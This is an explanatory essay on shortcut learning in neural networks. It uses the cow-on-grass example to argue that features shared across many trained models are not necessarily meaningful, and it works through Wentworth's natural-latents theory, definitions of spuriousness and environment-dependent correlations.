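# Redundantly encoded spurious features and the limits of convergence as a guide to meaning

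## Background: shortcuts, shared features and the argument from agreement

A neural network is a program that learns from examples instead of following written rules. Separately trained networks often compute the same things about their inputs, and some researchers take this agreement as evidence that those things reflect real structure in the world. But collections of examples also have quirks, and many networks may learn those too. The standard example is a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) that recognises cows by the grass behind them.

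### The cow on the grass

In the version in *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), the program has to tell cows from camels. An engineer collects photographs and labels each one "cow" or "camel" to make the training data. The network starts with random weights, which are the numbers it uses to compute a guess for each photograph. The training procedure compares each guess with the label and adjusts the weights slightly to bring the two closer. A feature is any property of the input that a model can compute and use for prediction, and nobody specifies which features the network should use. The outline of the animal is a feature, and so is the amount of green in the lower half of the picture. If all the cows stand on pasture and all the camels on sand, the network can sort the training photographs as accurately by the green as by the outline.

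An ordinary test will not show which of the two the network relies on. Engineers usually set aside a random part of the data before training and measure accuracy on it afterwards. These test data are "i.i.d." with the training data (independent and identically distributed, meaning they come from the same source in the same way), so their cows also stand on grass. Telling the two rules apart requires "out-of-distribution" data, which come from a different source or situation, such as a picture of a cow on a beach.

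In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave pictures of cows to a commercial image-labelling service. For a cow on an Alpine pasture, the top labels were "cow", "pasture" and "grass", each with a confidence of 0.99. For cows by the sea, they were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". The top five labels for a second seaside picture included "mammal" but not "cow".

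These are single pictures chosen to make a point. The same paper's main experiment, which used images from 20 motion-triggered wildlife cameras in the American Southwest, gives stronger evidence. The researchers trained a classifier on images from ten of the locations, then tested it on unseen images from those ten and on images from nine others. The error rate was 19% at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones, although both had the same kinds of animals. Each location is an environment, meaning a source or condition of data with its own correlations. Cropping the images to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, so the rate at new locations was still more than double. Scenery probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since cameras and lighting also differ between locations.

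Vision models newer than the networks of 2018 still have this problem. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared how well five families of modern vision models recognise objects in usual pairings (a cow with a bird) and unusual ones (a cow with a clock). All five did 5 to 11 percentage points worse on the unusual pairings. Larger models narrowed the gap but did not close it, and more pretraining data did not narrow it.

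### Shortcuts and learners

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) described the cow example and many similar failures as shortcut learning. They sort the rules a network might learn by the data on which they work. Most conceivable rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on fresh data from the same source, which is overfitting. Shortcuts pass this i.i.d. test but fail out of distribution, where the rule the designers intended still works.

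A core feature is one whose link to the label holds in every setting where the model is meant to work, such as the shape of a cow. A spurious feature is linked to the label in the training data, but the link fails in at least one setting where the model is meant to work. For example, grass is a spurious feature for the label "cow" if the model must also recognize cows on beaches. A shortcut is a learned rule that relies on a spurious feature.

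In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always sat in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons in the other two corners. The network could have told them apart by shape alone, by the number of white pixels alone (the moons were smaller), or by position alone. It learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance on pictures where position no longer matched the category. The people who set the task expected the network to use shape, but nothing in the training data marked shape as the right answer.

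The network in this experiment treated every position in the picture separately. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in the picture, could not have taken the shortcut. What a network learns therefore depends on more than the data. Geirhos and colleagues list four ingredients: the architecture (the layout of the network's computations), the training data, the loss function (the score that training reduces) and the optimisation procedure that adjusts the weights. Here, "learner" means a model together with its architecture, training objective and training procedure.

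Two learners can differ in many of these respects or in almost none. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, assume that the smallest change is a change of random seed, the number from which the computer generates the initial weights. Networks that differ only in their seeds start and finish with different weights. If they all still contain a detector for green ground, their particular starting weights cannot be the reason. Possible reasons still include the shared data, the shared architecture and the way the world is.

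### Artifacts of background, texture and wording

An artifact is a regularity that comes from the way people collected or labelled a dataset. The clearest example is the background of a photograph. People photograph cows where cows usually are, and a network trained on those photographs may mistake the place for the animal. Geirhos and colleagues mention a network that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

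Texture is a less obvious case. Standard networks classify a picture with a cat's shape and an elephant's skin as an elephant. Wrinkled grey skin is a real feature of elephants, but the artifact is in the collection of photographs, where texture alone identifies the object so often that a network can largely ignore shape.

In text, the artifact is often a habit of phrasing. Many language datasets consist of sentences that annotators were paid to write, and people who write hundreds of such sentences fall into patterns. On one dataset of arguments, the language model BERT could pick the correct line of reasoning more often than chance by detecting the word "not". Its performance dropped to chance after researchers removed such superficial correlations from the data. Geirhos and colleagues add that collecting more data rarely removes shortcut opportunities, because a larger collection tends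 to have the same systematic biases.

### The idea that shared features are real ones

A more hopeful idea comes in three forms. The natural abstraction hypothesis, due to the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, is that the world supports compact summaries which a wide range of minds will learn to use. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) gives the example of a gear, which consists of a huge number of moving atoms, though predicting the gearbox requires only the gear's angle of rotation. In interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed universality, the claim that analogous features, and analogous circuits connecting them, form across models and tasks. The broadest form is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which concerns representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes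 internally for its inputs. Citing measurements across many models, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that the representations of different networks, even those trained on images and those trained on text, are converging on one statistical model of the reality behind the data. The paper compares this to convergent realism, the view in the philosophy of science that successive theories get closer to the truth.

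All three proposals came with reservations. Wentworth calls the hypothesis an empirical claim that still needs testing. Olah and colleagues called universality speculative and their evidence for it anecdotal. That evidence was mainly a few low-level features, such as curve detectors, found in several vision networks. They also noted that two networks might only seem to share a feature. For example, detectors for fur texture and for dog bodies would respond to much the same pictures but still be importantly different. Huh and colleagues restrict their claim to systems that perform well on many tasks. They concede that for any special purpose there may be shortcuts, or effective representations "detached from reality".

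Researchers already use agreement between models to find important features. Gurnee and colleagues base this strategy on the universality claim. They compared five language models that differed only in their random seeds and found that between 1% and 5% of neurons had close counterparts in the other models. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation.

The best recent support for the strategy comes from Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They broke down the representations of 162 vision models into simpler dimensions and scored each dimension by how consistently it reappeared in the other models. For a sample of these dimensions, they then showed people the images that scored highest on each. The raters found no interpretable pattern in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared. The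 difference is striking, but it concerns whether people can make sense of a dimension. A dimension that grouped pictures of green fields would have been easy to interpret, but could still be a poor guide to whether a picture contains a cow.

### The argument and the challenge to it

Together, these ideas suggest an argument from agreement. "Meaningful" here loosely describes whatever reflects the structure of the world and would hold up beyond one dataset.

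1. Meaningful abstractions are redundantly encoded: an observer can recover them from many separate parts of a system.
2. Many different learners pick up redundantly encoded information.
3. So what many learners share is probably meaningful.

The first premise comes from Wentworth's programme, whose later work on natural latents tries to make it exact. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a critical summary of the programme by three other researchers, explains redundancy with the same gear example. Any small patch of the metal is enough to work out how fast the whole gear is turning, given the patch's distance from the axis, but not to work out the velocity of a single atom on the far side.

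The second premise rests on the idea that every learner sees only part of the world, and that information present in many places is the most likely to appear in that part. The third step turns this into a method. Researchers can observe what networks have in common, and step 3 is meant to let them infer from this what is meaningful.

Artifacts may be redundantly encoded too. In a typical pasture photograph, grass fills most of the frame around the cow. If you cover half of the picture, the other half will very likely still show grass, but it may not show the cow. The grass also recurs across pictures by photographers who never met, because they all found their cows in similar places. An annotator's habit of using "not" is likewise spread over hundreds of sentences. If this counts as redundancy, premise 2 applies to the grass as much as to the cow. Many learners will learn the grass cue, and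 anyone who then takes step 3 will mistake a shared shortcut for a meaningful abstraction.

Geirhos and colleagues tell a story about rats that appeared to distinguish subtle shades of colour in a maze, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were actually smelling the paint. Testing more rats in the same maze would have strengthened the mistaken impression that they could see the differences.

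Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a related objection to the Platonic hypothesis. They argue that similarity between networks does not establish convergence on reality, because it could equally mean that training on a lot of data tends to produce the same handy internal organisation. They also cite *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which remeasured the reported similarities and found that many of them disappeared after a correction for model size.

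The argument also has a logical gap, which would remain even if both premises were true. The premises lead from meaning to redundancy and from redundancy to sharing, but step 3 infers meaning from sharing, and a conditional does not entail its converse. *Natural Abstractions* explicitly makes this point about the first link, noting that natural abstractions are functions of redundant information but not every such function is a natural abstraction. A gear's speed and temperature are both redundantly encoded, so an arbitrary weighted sum of the two is as well, but nobody would call that sum a natural concept. The grass rule involves the same reversal. Nearly every cow in the training data stands on grass, but it does not follow that whatever stands on grass is a cow.

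Step 3 says only "probably", so the converse can have exceptions as long as most shared features are meaningful. Suppose a researcher examines equal numbers of meaningful features and artifacts, and 90% of the meaningful ones appear in most networks. If 10% of the artifacts do too, nine out of ten shared features are meaningful. If 90% of the artifacts do, only half of the shared features are meaningful, the same proportion as among all the features examined. Premises 1 and 2 support a high rate of sharing among meaningful features but don't establish the rate among artifacts.

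## Redundancy: when information can be recovered from many places

Whether the grass behind a cow counts as redundantly encoded depends on the definition of redundancy, and Wentworth has given two. Both start from the intuition, described in *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, that "pencil" is a good concept because the world contains many pencils. Someone can learn from almost any pencil that pencils usually have a graphite core, and then predict what is inside the next one. On this view, a good abstraction is information that people can learn in many places and use in many others.

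The grass behind the cows fits this intuition too, but the formal definitions might still exclude it.

### Resampling

Wentworth's earlier definition uses a procedure called resampling. It applies to any system of many variables, given their joint probability distribution.

1. Start with a value for every variable.
2. Pick one variable at random and erase its value.
3. Draw a new value for it, using the probabilities that follow from the current values of all the other variables.
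4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then check what the final values still reveal about the original ones.

Whatever survives is redundant information, because at every step the other variables must have held enough to restore it.

In the gear example, each variable gives the positions and velocities of the hundred or so atoms in a patch of metal a few nanometres across. Suppose the procedure erases one patch. The average motion of the atoms in the other patches still shows how fast the gear is turning, so the new values for the erased patch will match that speed. But distant patches hold no record of how the erased patch's individual atoms were rattling, so the procedure fills in new random rattling. After many repetitions, none of the original rattling is left, but the gear's speed has hardly changed.

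A smaller example has only two variables, the toss of a fair coin and a written note of the result that is always accurate. Suppose the coin came up heads. If the procedure erases the coin's value, the note still reads "H", so the new value is heads again. If it then erases the note, it can restore the "H" from the coin. This can go on forever, because each variable holds the information while the other is blank.

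If the note is wrong 10% of the time, a note that reads "H" makes heads only 90% likely when the procedure erases and redraws the coin. The next redraw copies whatever the coin now shows, again with a 10% chance of error, and the system has no way to correct earlier mistakes. If both variables start as heads, the chance that the latest value is still heads is 90% after one redraw, 82% after two, 55% after ten and 51% after twenty. At 51%, the latest value carries almost no information about the original toss. Wentworth argues more generally that only perfectly conserved information lasts indefinitely.

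No record in the real world is perfect, so this seems to rule out nearly everything, but a large number of imperfect records can make up for that. Wentworth shows this with a stick measured many times. The procedure repeatedly redraws the stick's length from the measurements, then the measurements from the length. With n measurements, each with a typical error of σ, the length drifts by about σ/√n per round and about σ√(T/n) over T rounds. For 10,000 measurements with a typical error of 1 millimetre, the drift is about 0.1 millimetres after 100 rounds. Information about the original length would still disappear eventually, so in practice "redundant" means that the information disappears slowly.

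The cow photographs are like the stick. Thousands of them together establish that cows stand on grass, though no single photograph does, and altering any one of them would hardly weaken the pattern.

*Natural Abstractions* points out that statisticians already use almost the same procedure, called Gibbs sampling. They want the starting values to fade quickly, and redundant information prevents this. The same critique notes that redrawing one variable at a time is a weak test for redundancy, since information in just two places can survive, as it does with the coin and the note. A stricter version would redraw several variables at once.

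### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, replaced resampling with two conditions that also work for small systems. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same system in several parts, X₁, X₂ and so on. Each agent explains the observations with latent variables, which are quantities that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a die. A latent variable Λ can meet either or both of these conditions:

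- Mediation: once an observer knows Λ, the parts carry no further information about one another. The rolls of a loaded die are related only through its bias, so someone who knows the bias learns nothing about the next roll from the last one.
- Redundancy: each part alone is enough to work out Λ, at least approximately. In symbols, H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every part i.

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result the observer already knows has an entropy of 0. H(Λ | Xᵢ) is the average uncertainty about Λ that remains after the observer sees part i, and ε is a small tolerance.

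A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. For example, if the parts are well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium, the temperature of the gas is a natural latent. Any chunk gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and someone who already knows the temperature learns nothing about the atoms in one chunk by examining another.

Each condition is easy to meet alone. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* gives two trivial examples. A constant, such as the number 7, passes the redundancy test because an observer can know it without looking at anything. A copy of X₁ passes the mediation test because once an observer knows X₁, X₂ provides no further information about it.

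The central theorem is that a latent that mediates between the parts determines every variable that is redundant across them. The proof is short when mediation and redundancy hold exactly and there are only two parts, X₁ and X₂. Let Λ be the mediator and Λ′ the redundant variable. An observer can compute Λ′ from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and always gets the same answer. Once the value of Λ is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation, so the two answers are independent too. But two quantities that always agree can only be independent if neither varies. So for each value of Λ there is only one possible value of Λ′, which means that Λ determines Λ′.

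If the conditions hold only approximately, the remaining uncertainty H(Λ′ | Λ) is at most the sum of the mediation error (the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once the observer knows Λ) and the redundancy errors for X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two majorities nearly always agree, unless the coin is close to fair. On average, one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias then leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

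If Alice uses a natural latent, the theorem guarantees that it is a function of any latents Bob uses that mediate between the parts. Only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially mediates between the two. Alice's latent is a function of his in both cases only if she can recover it from either part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

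The guarantee assumes that the agents make the same predictions about the observations and agree on how to divide them into parts. Almost identical predictions are not enough, since in one counterexample two agents make them and still have natural latents that differ by a million bits. Separately trained networks rarely predict exactly alike, and a network that only sorts pictures into cows and camels does not predict the pictures at all. For learners like these, the theorem is at best suggestive. Wentworth and Lorell write only that they "intuitively expect" that systems with limited capacity will often represent natural latents, so the second premise of the argument from agreement, that many learners pick up redundant information, remains unproved.

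Where the assumptions hold, the theorem applies to grass as well as temperature. Suppose someone cuts each photograph of a cow or camel into left and right halves, and each half shows some of the ground. The type of ground, grass or sand, is then redundant, so any model that fully explains how the two halves are related must contain it. That is the right result, because the grass is in the picture. But the theorem covers only pictures and their parts, not labels, so it doesn't establish whether grass is a good reason to answer "cow".

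Many latents meet only a weaker form of the redundancy condition. The discussion of *Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic Natural Latent* gives the example of the temperature of a room with a mirror in it. If you know whether the mirror is foggy, the feeling on your skin adds almost nothing about the temperature, yet neither gives you the exact temperature. Wentworth and Lorell hoped to show that wherever such a latent exists, another exists that meets the strict condition, but a note on the online version of *Natural Latents* reports a fatal flaw in their proof. Lorell closed this gap in August 2026 with a computer-checked proof in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, which shows that the total error of the strict latent is at most 1,771 times that of the weaker one. Others have since lowered this factor to 96, and numerical tests suggest that the true value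 is around 2. Until someone proves a factor close to 2, the result is informative only for very small errors. At a factor of 96, an error of 0.001 bits becomes at most 0.096 bits, but an error of 0.08 bits could become nearly 8.

### Fur, outlines and bicycles

Which features count as redundant can depend on the choice of parts. Suppose that a set of animal pictures is cut into small patches and, for simplicity, that every patch lies on the animal. Each animal has either fur or bare, wrinkled skin, and the outline of either a cat or an elephant. All four combinations, including furry elephants, are equally common.

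Before looking at a picture, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the texture and 1 bit about the outline. If one patch reveals the texture with 99% accuracy, the remaining uncertainty is

H(texture | patch) = −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits.

With a tolerance of 0.1 bits, texture passes. But a patch from the middle of the animal's side looks much the same whatever the outline. If the observer can guess the outline from one patch with only 55% accuracy, H(outline | patch) is about 0.99 bits, so shape fails. These accuracies are only illustrative, though Geirhos and colleagues noted that texture alone often identifies the object in ordinary photo collections. The tolerance is also a choice. An accuracy of 90% would leave 0.47 bits, and the theory doesn't specify whether that is too much.

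Now suppose the parts are several whole photographs of one animal. Each photograph shows the outline, so if an observer can recognise it with 99% accuracy, H(outline | photograph) is 0.08 bits and shape passes. Texture still passes. The direction of the light could probably be recovered from many patches of a single photograph, but it fails if the photographs were taken at different times of day. The ground passes if every photograph shows the animal in the same field, but fails if some show it on a beach.

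Wentworth and Lorell illustrate redundancy with the colour of a bicycle. The parts are small patches of a picture, and the colour is redundant to the extent that any one patch reveals it. In an actual photograph, many patches would show only the road or a wall and so would not reveal the colour. Condensation, a newer theory by Sam Eisenstat, is more flexible here because it assigns each latent to a particular subset of the parts. The colour could then be assigned to the patches that show the bicycle, and the grass in a cow photograph to the patches that show the ground.

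*A Summary of Condensation and its Relation to Natural Latents* also distinguishes strong redundancy, where any single part is enough, from weak redundancy, where an observer may need all the parts but one. An animal's outline is not strongly redundant across small patches, but it would usually be weakly redundant, since covering one patch rarely hides what the animal is. Resampling one patch at a time tests for weak redundancy, so shape counts as redundant under only one of Wentworth's two definitions. *Condensation and Relevance* gives the subject of a photograph as an example of something an observer can determine only from the whole image.

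The size of the parts also matters. One roll of a die reveals little about its bias, so *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* recommends dividing 1,000 rolls into two or three large groups. Either half of the rolls then gives roughly the same estimate of the bias. Similarly, someone may recognise an elephant from half a picture but not from a small patch.

All these results also depend on the data. The dataset above separated texture from outline only because it included furry elephants. In ordinary photographs, where cats have fur and elephants don't, a patch of fur reveals the cat's outline with the same 99% accuracy, so both shape and texture pass the test. Two features that always occur together count as the same information. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* makes a related point with a field of tall yellow sunflowers and short red tulips. "Red and short" is a natural way to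 define a tulip in those data, but it would stop working if someone painted all the tulips blue.

### The critique by Chan, Lang and Jenner

In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), which predates the newer formulation, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner observe that not every function of redundant information is a natural abstraction. This points to a gap in the mathematics. The definitions pick out all the redundant information in a system at once, and none of the theorems divides it into separate concepts, such as a gear's speed and its temperature.

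They also objected that the definitions depend on the choice of variables. Suppose two particles on a line are always on the same side of zero. If the variables are the two positions, the side is redundant, because either position reveals it. But physicists often describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance vector between the particles. The distance vector does not reveal the side, so nothing is redundant in this description, even though the physical system is the same.

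Wentworth replied that the universe provides a preferred way to divide things up because causes act locally, so nobody has reason to use variables that mix the states of five distant regions of space. One critic was not convinced and objected that a centre of mass mixes the positions of many particles but is still a reasonable variable. The newer theory does not settle this dispute, since Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents agree on some division. Even if the appeal to locality succeeded, it would not help much with artifacts, because a patch, a photograph and a hospital's archive are all local in the relevant sense, as are both grass and cows.

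Another objection was that the early theorems concern infinite limits, whereas most useful concepts apply only over limited distances. The speed of a gear matters to someone standing next to it, but makes no detectable difference in another galaxy. Wentworth agreed, and later admitted that finite systems had turned out harder than he expected. The tolerance ε in the 2025 version largely resolves this objection.

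He also agreed that the theory ignores how a system encodes its information. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of a scrambling function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled message contains all the information in the original, but nobody can use it. This problem remains in the newer theory, where "Alice's latent is a function of Bob's" means only that some function exists, however hard it is to compute. This matters for neural networks because they can learn only what they can extract.

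The critics also thought that Wentworth had overstated what he had proved. He had described it as "basically proven" that a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system can capture the information relevant far away. They replied that the theorems do not address the number of dimensions, and he conceded that he had been "a bit overexcited". He had also told them that the proof sketch for one theorem about resampling was incorrect and that the theorem itself might be false. But he generally defended his informal style, arguing that formal detail is wasted before researchers have found the right concepts. The 2025 theorem has a full proof, but no one has yet proved that most learners will come to use the same abstractions. Chan, Lang and Jenner recommend judging that claim mainly on other evidence, such as experiments.

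### What redundancy can range over

"Recoverable from many places" can mean at least five things, depending on what the places are. These meanings give different results when applied to the grass behind cows.

| Redundancy across | What an observer would check | Role in the theory | Grass behind cows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of an input | Does each patch reveal the feature? | A standard choice of parts, as with the gear and the bicycle | Passes for patches that show the ground |
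| Cues for one label | Does each of several features reveal the label? | A possible choice of parts | Grass is one of the cues |
| Examples in a dataset | Does each batch of examples reveal the same pattern? | A standard choice of parts, as with pencils and rolls of a die | Passes |
| Environments | Does the pattern hold in each source of data? | A possible choice of parts, but not a requirement | Fails if one source has cows on beaches |
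| Learners | Does each trained network contain the feature? | Something to derive, not an assumption | An empirical question |

The theorems hold for any choice of variables, though Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the variables as parts separated in space or time.

When several features are cues for one label, the label is the redundant variable and the features are the parts. If every cow in the training data stands on grass and every camel on sand, either the animal's outline or the ground is enough to identify the label. If the details of the ground don't otherwise depend on those of the outline, the label also mediates between the two. "Cow or camel" is then a natural latent, and within those data it can be recovered as well from the ground as from the animal. The stars and moons in the experiment by Geirhos and colleagues had the same structure, since shape, size and position all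 revealed the category.

Text artifacts can be redundant across examples without being redundant across the parts of each example. If an annotator habitually uses "not", the habit will be visible in any large batch of their sentences, but within each sentence the cue may depend on that single word, so covering it removes the cue.

Redundancy across environments is the hardest of these for an artifact to show. If a pattern comes from the way one team collected its data, it should weaken or disappear in data that another team collected differently. The wildlife cameras used by Beery and colleagues allowed such a check because each location had its own scenery. The check reveals more when the environments are more varied. If photographers in ten countries all find their cows on pasture, grass will predict "cow" in all ten environments.

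Redundancy across learners is a property of trained networks, whereas the other four kinds are properties of the data. If a researcher calls a feature redundant because many networks contain it, the second premise of the argument from agreement becomes true by definition. The first premise then becomes the claim that meaningful features are the ones many networks learn, which is the claim that needs support.

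## Spuriousness: a real feature with an unreliable link to the label

The grass in a cow photograph is real, and a grass detector would work equally well on any continent. But inferring "cow" from grass fails when the cow is on a beach. Under the definition given earlier, grass is spurious because its link to the label is unreliable. Researchers also use "spurious" in other senses, so a feature can be spurious in one sense but not in another.

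### What researchers mean by "spurious"

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, reviewed 200 papers and analysed 65 in depth. They start from statistics, where a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. It may be a coincidence, or a third variable may cause both. A common test is to imagine changing one variable and nothing else, and ask whether the other would change too. Putting grass under a camel does not make it a cow, so the correlation between grass and the label "cow" is spurious in this sense.

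Machine-learning papers rarely apply this test, and researchers cannot intervene when all they have is a fixed set of training data. Bell and Wang found that researchers usually object to a correlation for other reasons: it is irrelevant to the task, it fails on new data, a person would not use it, or it does harm.

Failure on new data is the easiest sense of spuriousness to make precise. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) call a correlation spurious if we do not expect it to hold in future as it did in the past. They look for signs of this by comparing data from different environments. In their example, 80% of the cows in one set of pictures stand on green pasture, compared with 90% in a set from another country. The link is strong in both sets, but the variation suggests that it depends on where the pictures were taken. Engineers usually destroy this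 evidence by shuffling the data from all sources together.

Which features are relevant depends on the label. Bell and Wang discuss a photograph of an angler holding up a fish, taken from ImageNet, a large image collection. The label is "tench", so only the fish counts as relevant. Most people would say the picture is mainly of a person, but "angler" and "person" are not among the 1,000 available labels. Judging relevance by what a human would use has a similar weakness, because visual perception differs between cultures and developers of medical systems often want their systems to outperform people.

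The standard example of harm is Amazon's tool for screening job applicants, which learned from résumés that came mostly from men and rated women lower.

### Where the definitions disagree

Some features are spurious by every definition. One network meant to detect pneumonia in X-rays learned to use a metal token that technicians place on the patient. The token does not cause pneumonia, its position differs between hospitals, no doctor would use it for a diagnosis, and a wrong diagnosis could harm someone.

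In Bell and Wang's example of the moon, a link is spurious under some definitions but not others. The moon's phase affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. Lighting a beach with floodlights would not change the tides, so the link between brightness and tides is spurious in the statistical sense. But the link is stable, and a model that predicted tides from the brightness of the night might do fairly well.

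A small example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows the opposite disagreement. A variable X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂:

Y = X₁ + noise
X₂ = Y + noise

X₁ and the noise in Y both have variance σ², while the noise in X₂ has variance 1. The best multiplier for predicting Y from X₁ alone is 1, whatever the value of σ². The best multiplier for X₂ alone is σ²/(σ² + ½), which is 0.95 if σ² is 10 but only 0.17 if σ² is 0.1. Y causes X₂, but a rule for predicting Y from X₂ learned in one environment would fail in another with a different σ². Similarly, pneumonia causes coughing, but how strongly a cough suggests pneumonia depends on how common pneumonia is.

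Harm can conflict with both definitions. Online comments that mention minority groups are more often abusive, because these groups receive a lot of abuse. Bell and Wang describe this correlation as true and stable, but a filter that used it would also remove harmless posts by people who call themselves gay or lesbian. They conclude that spuriousness is "in the eye of the beholder". The choice of task and of the harms to avoid does depend on the beholder, but once people have settled what the label means and where the model has to work, whether a link holds there is a question of fact.

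### Informativeness and invariance

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, separates two easily confused questions: whether observing a feature on its own changes the probability of the label, and whether changing the feature would change the label.

If 95% of the pizza reviews in a dataset are positive and 95% of the sushi reviews are negative, the word "pizza" is highly informative about whether a review is positive. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a sentence such as "the pizza was amazing" would not change its sentiment. Eisenstein considers this the classic kind of spurious correlation, and the kind worth removing.

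Now suppose reviewers use four phrases equally often: "was great", "wasn't great", "was disappointing" and "wasn't disappointing". Half the phrases with "great" are positive, and so are half of those with "wasn't". No single word predicts the sentiment, yet changing any one reverses it. A table of correlations would therefore make "pizza" look important and "great" look useless. In response to a claim that all correlations between single words and labels are spurious, Eisenstein argues that no definition of spuriousness is meaningful without knowledge of the subject matter.

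Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn the second question into a requirement for models. Let Z be a property that should not affect the prediction, such as the cuisine in a restaurant review, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had the value z. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

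For example, changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" should not change the predicted sentiment. The definition does not specify which properties should not matter, and Veitch and colleagues leave the analyst to judge that for each problem.

Requiring invariance can also discard useful information. Suppose a model predicts whether shoppers will find a product review helpful, and the analyst wants it to ignore the reviewer's sentiment. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which are more helpful. A model that is invariant to sentiment can't use any detail that comes from enthusiasm, even if that detail helps shoppers in every environment.

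Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, show that a model should ignore some spurious features but needs to use others. They define spuriousness as 1 minus the probability of sufficiency, which is the chance that inserting the feature would produce the label. They also use the probability of necessity, which is the chance that the label would change if someone replaced the feature. A director's name in a film review scores low on both probabilities, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" is also spurious under this definition, because it often has high necessity but low sufficiency. A model has to read it but should not decide on it alone.

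### A feature, a label and a set of environments

Many of these disagreements arise because "spurious" sounds like a property of a feature. It is better to treat spuriousness as a relation between a feature, a label and a set of environments. Grass may be spurious for the label "cow" but is a core feature for the label "pasture". Grass is not spurious even for "cow" if the model will only ever see places where cows stand on grass and camels on sand.

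This also explains how grass can be redundantly encoded and still mislead. Any patch of the background may show the type of ground, in every environment, but how well the ground predicts the animal is a separate quantity.

Suppose that half of the pictures in each environment show cows and half show camels. The ground "matches" the label when a cow stands on grass or a camel on sand, and the match rate is the same for both animals. Before seeing the picture, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the label. If the ground matches in 95% of pictures, an observer who sees only the ground still has

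H(label | ground) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits.

We can add two more environments of the same size. In one, the ground matches in 50% of pictures, so it gives no information about the animal. In the other, it matches in only 5%, because most of the cows stand on sand and most of the camels on grass. Across all three environments, the ground matches in (95 + 50 + 5)/3 = 50% of pictures, and the uncertainty is back to 1 bit.

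A learner that can tell which environment a picture comes from can do better. It can trust the ground in the first environment, ignore it in the second and reverse the rule in the third. Its average uncertainty about the label is (0.29 + 1 + 0.29)/3 ≈ 0.52 bits.

The table adds the uncertainty about the ground itself, on the assumption that one background patch identifies it with 99% accuracy everywhere.

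| | 95% match | 50% match | 5% match | Pool, environment unknown | Pool, environment known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the ground, given one patch | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits |
| Uncertainty about the label, given the ground | 0.29 bits | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 1 bit | 0.52 bits |
| Best accuracy using the ground alone | 95% | 50% | 95% | 50% | 80% |

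The first row never changes. If many networks contain a grass detector, they may all detect grass correctly. Their agreement isn't evidence that grass indicates a cow, which is a claim about the second row.

With a tolerance of 0.3 bits, the label is redundant between the animal and the ground in the 95% environment, but not across the pool. (The stricter tolerance of 0.1 bits used earlier would require a match rate of about 99%.) The label is also redundant in the 5% environment, because entropy measures the strength of a link but not its direction. A check for redundancy across environments must therefore test whether the ground is informative in each and whether the same rule works in each.

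Environments of equal size are a special case. If 80% of the pictures came from the first environment and 10% from each of the others, the ground would match in 81.5% of the pool and leave about 0.69 bits of uncertainty. A learner trained without environment labels would still gain a lot from the shortcut. Adding varied data removes that gain only if the exceptions are common enough to cancel the rule.

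### Learners that can identify the environment

*A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) describes artificial data that work like the balanced pool. Each spurious feature has opposite correlations with the label in the two halves of the data, so it is independent of the label overall. The designers then shuffle the examples to hide which half each came from.

Real environments often leave traces that shuffling does not remove. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, write down the predictions of both kinds of learner. In their notation x is the input, y the label and e the environment:

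- environment unknown: p(y | x) = Σₑ p(y | x, e) p(e)
- environment inferred from the input: p(y | x) = Σₑ p(y | x, e) p(e | x)

The only difference is the weight on each environment. A learner that cannot identify the environment weights each one by how common it is overall, while one that can identify it uses how likely each one is for this picture.

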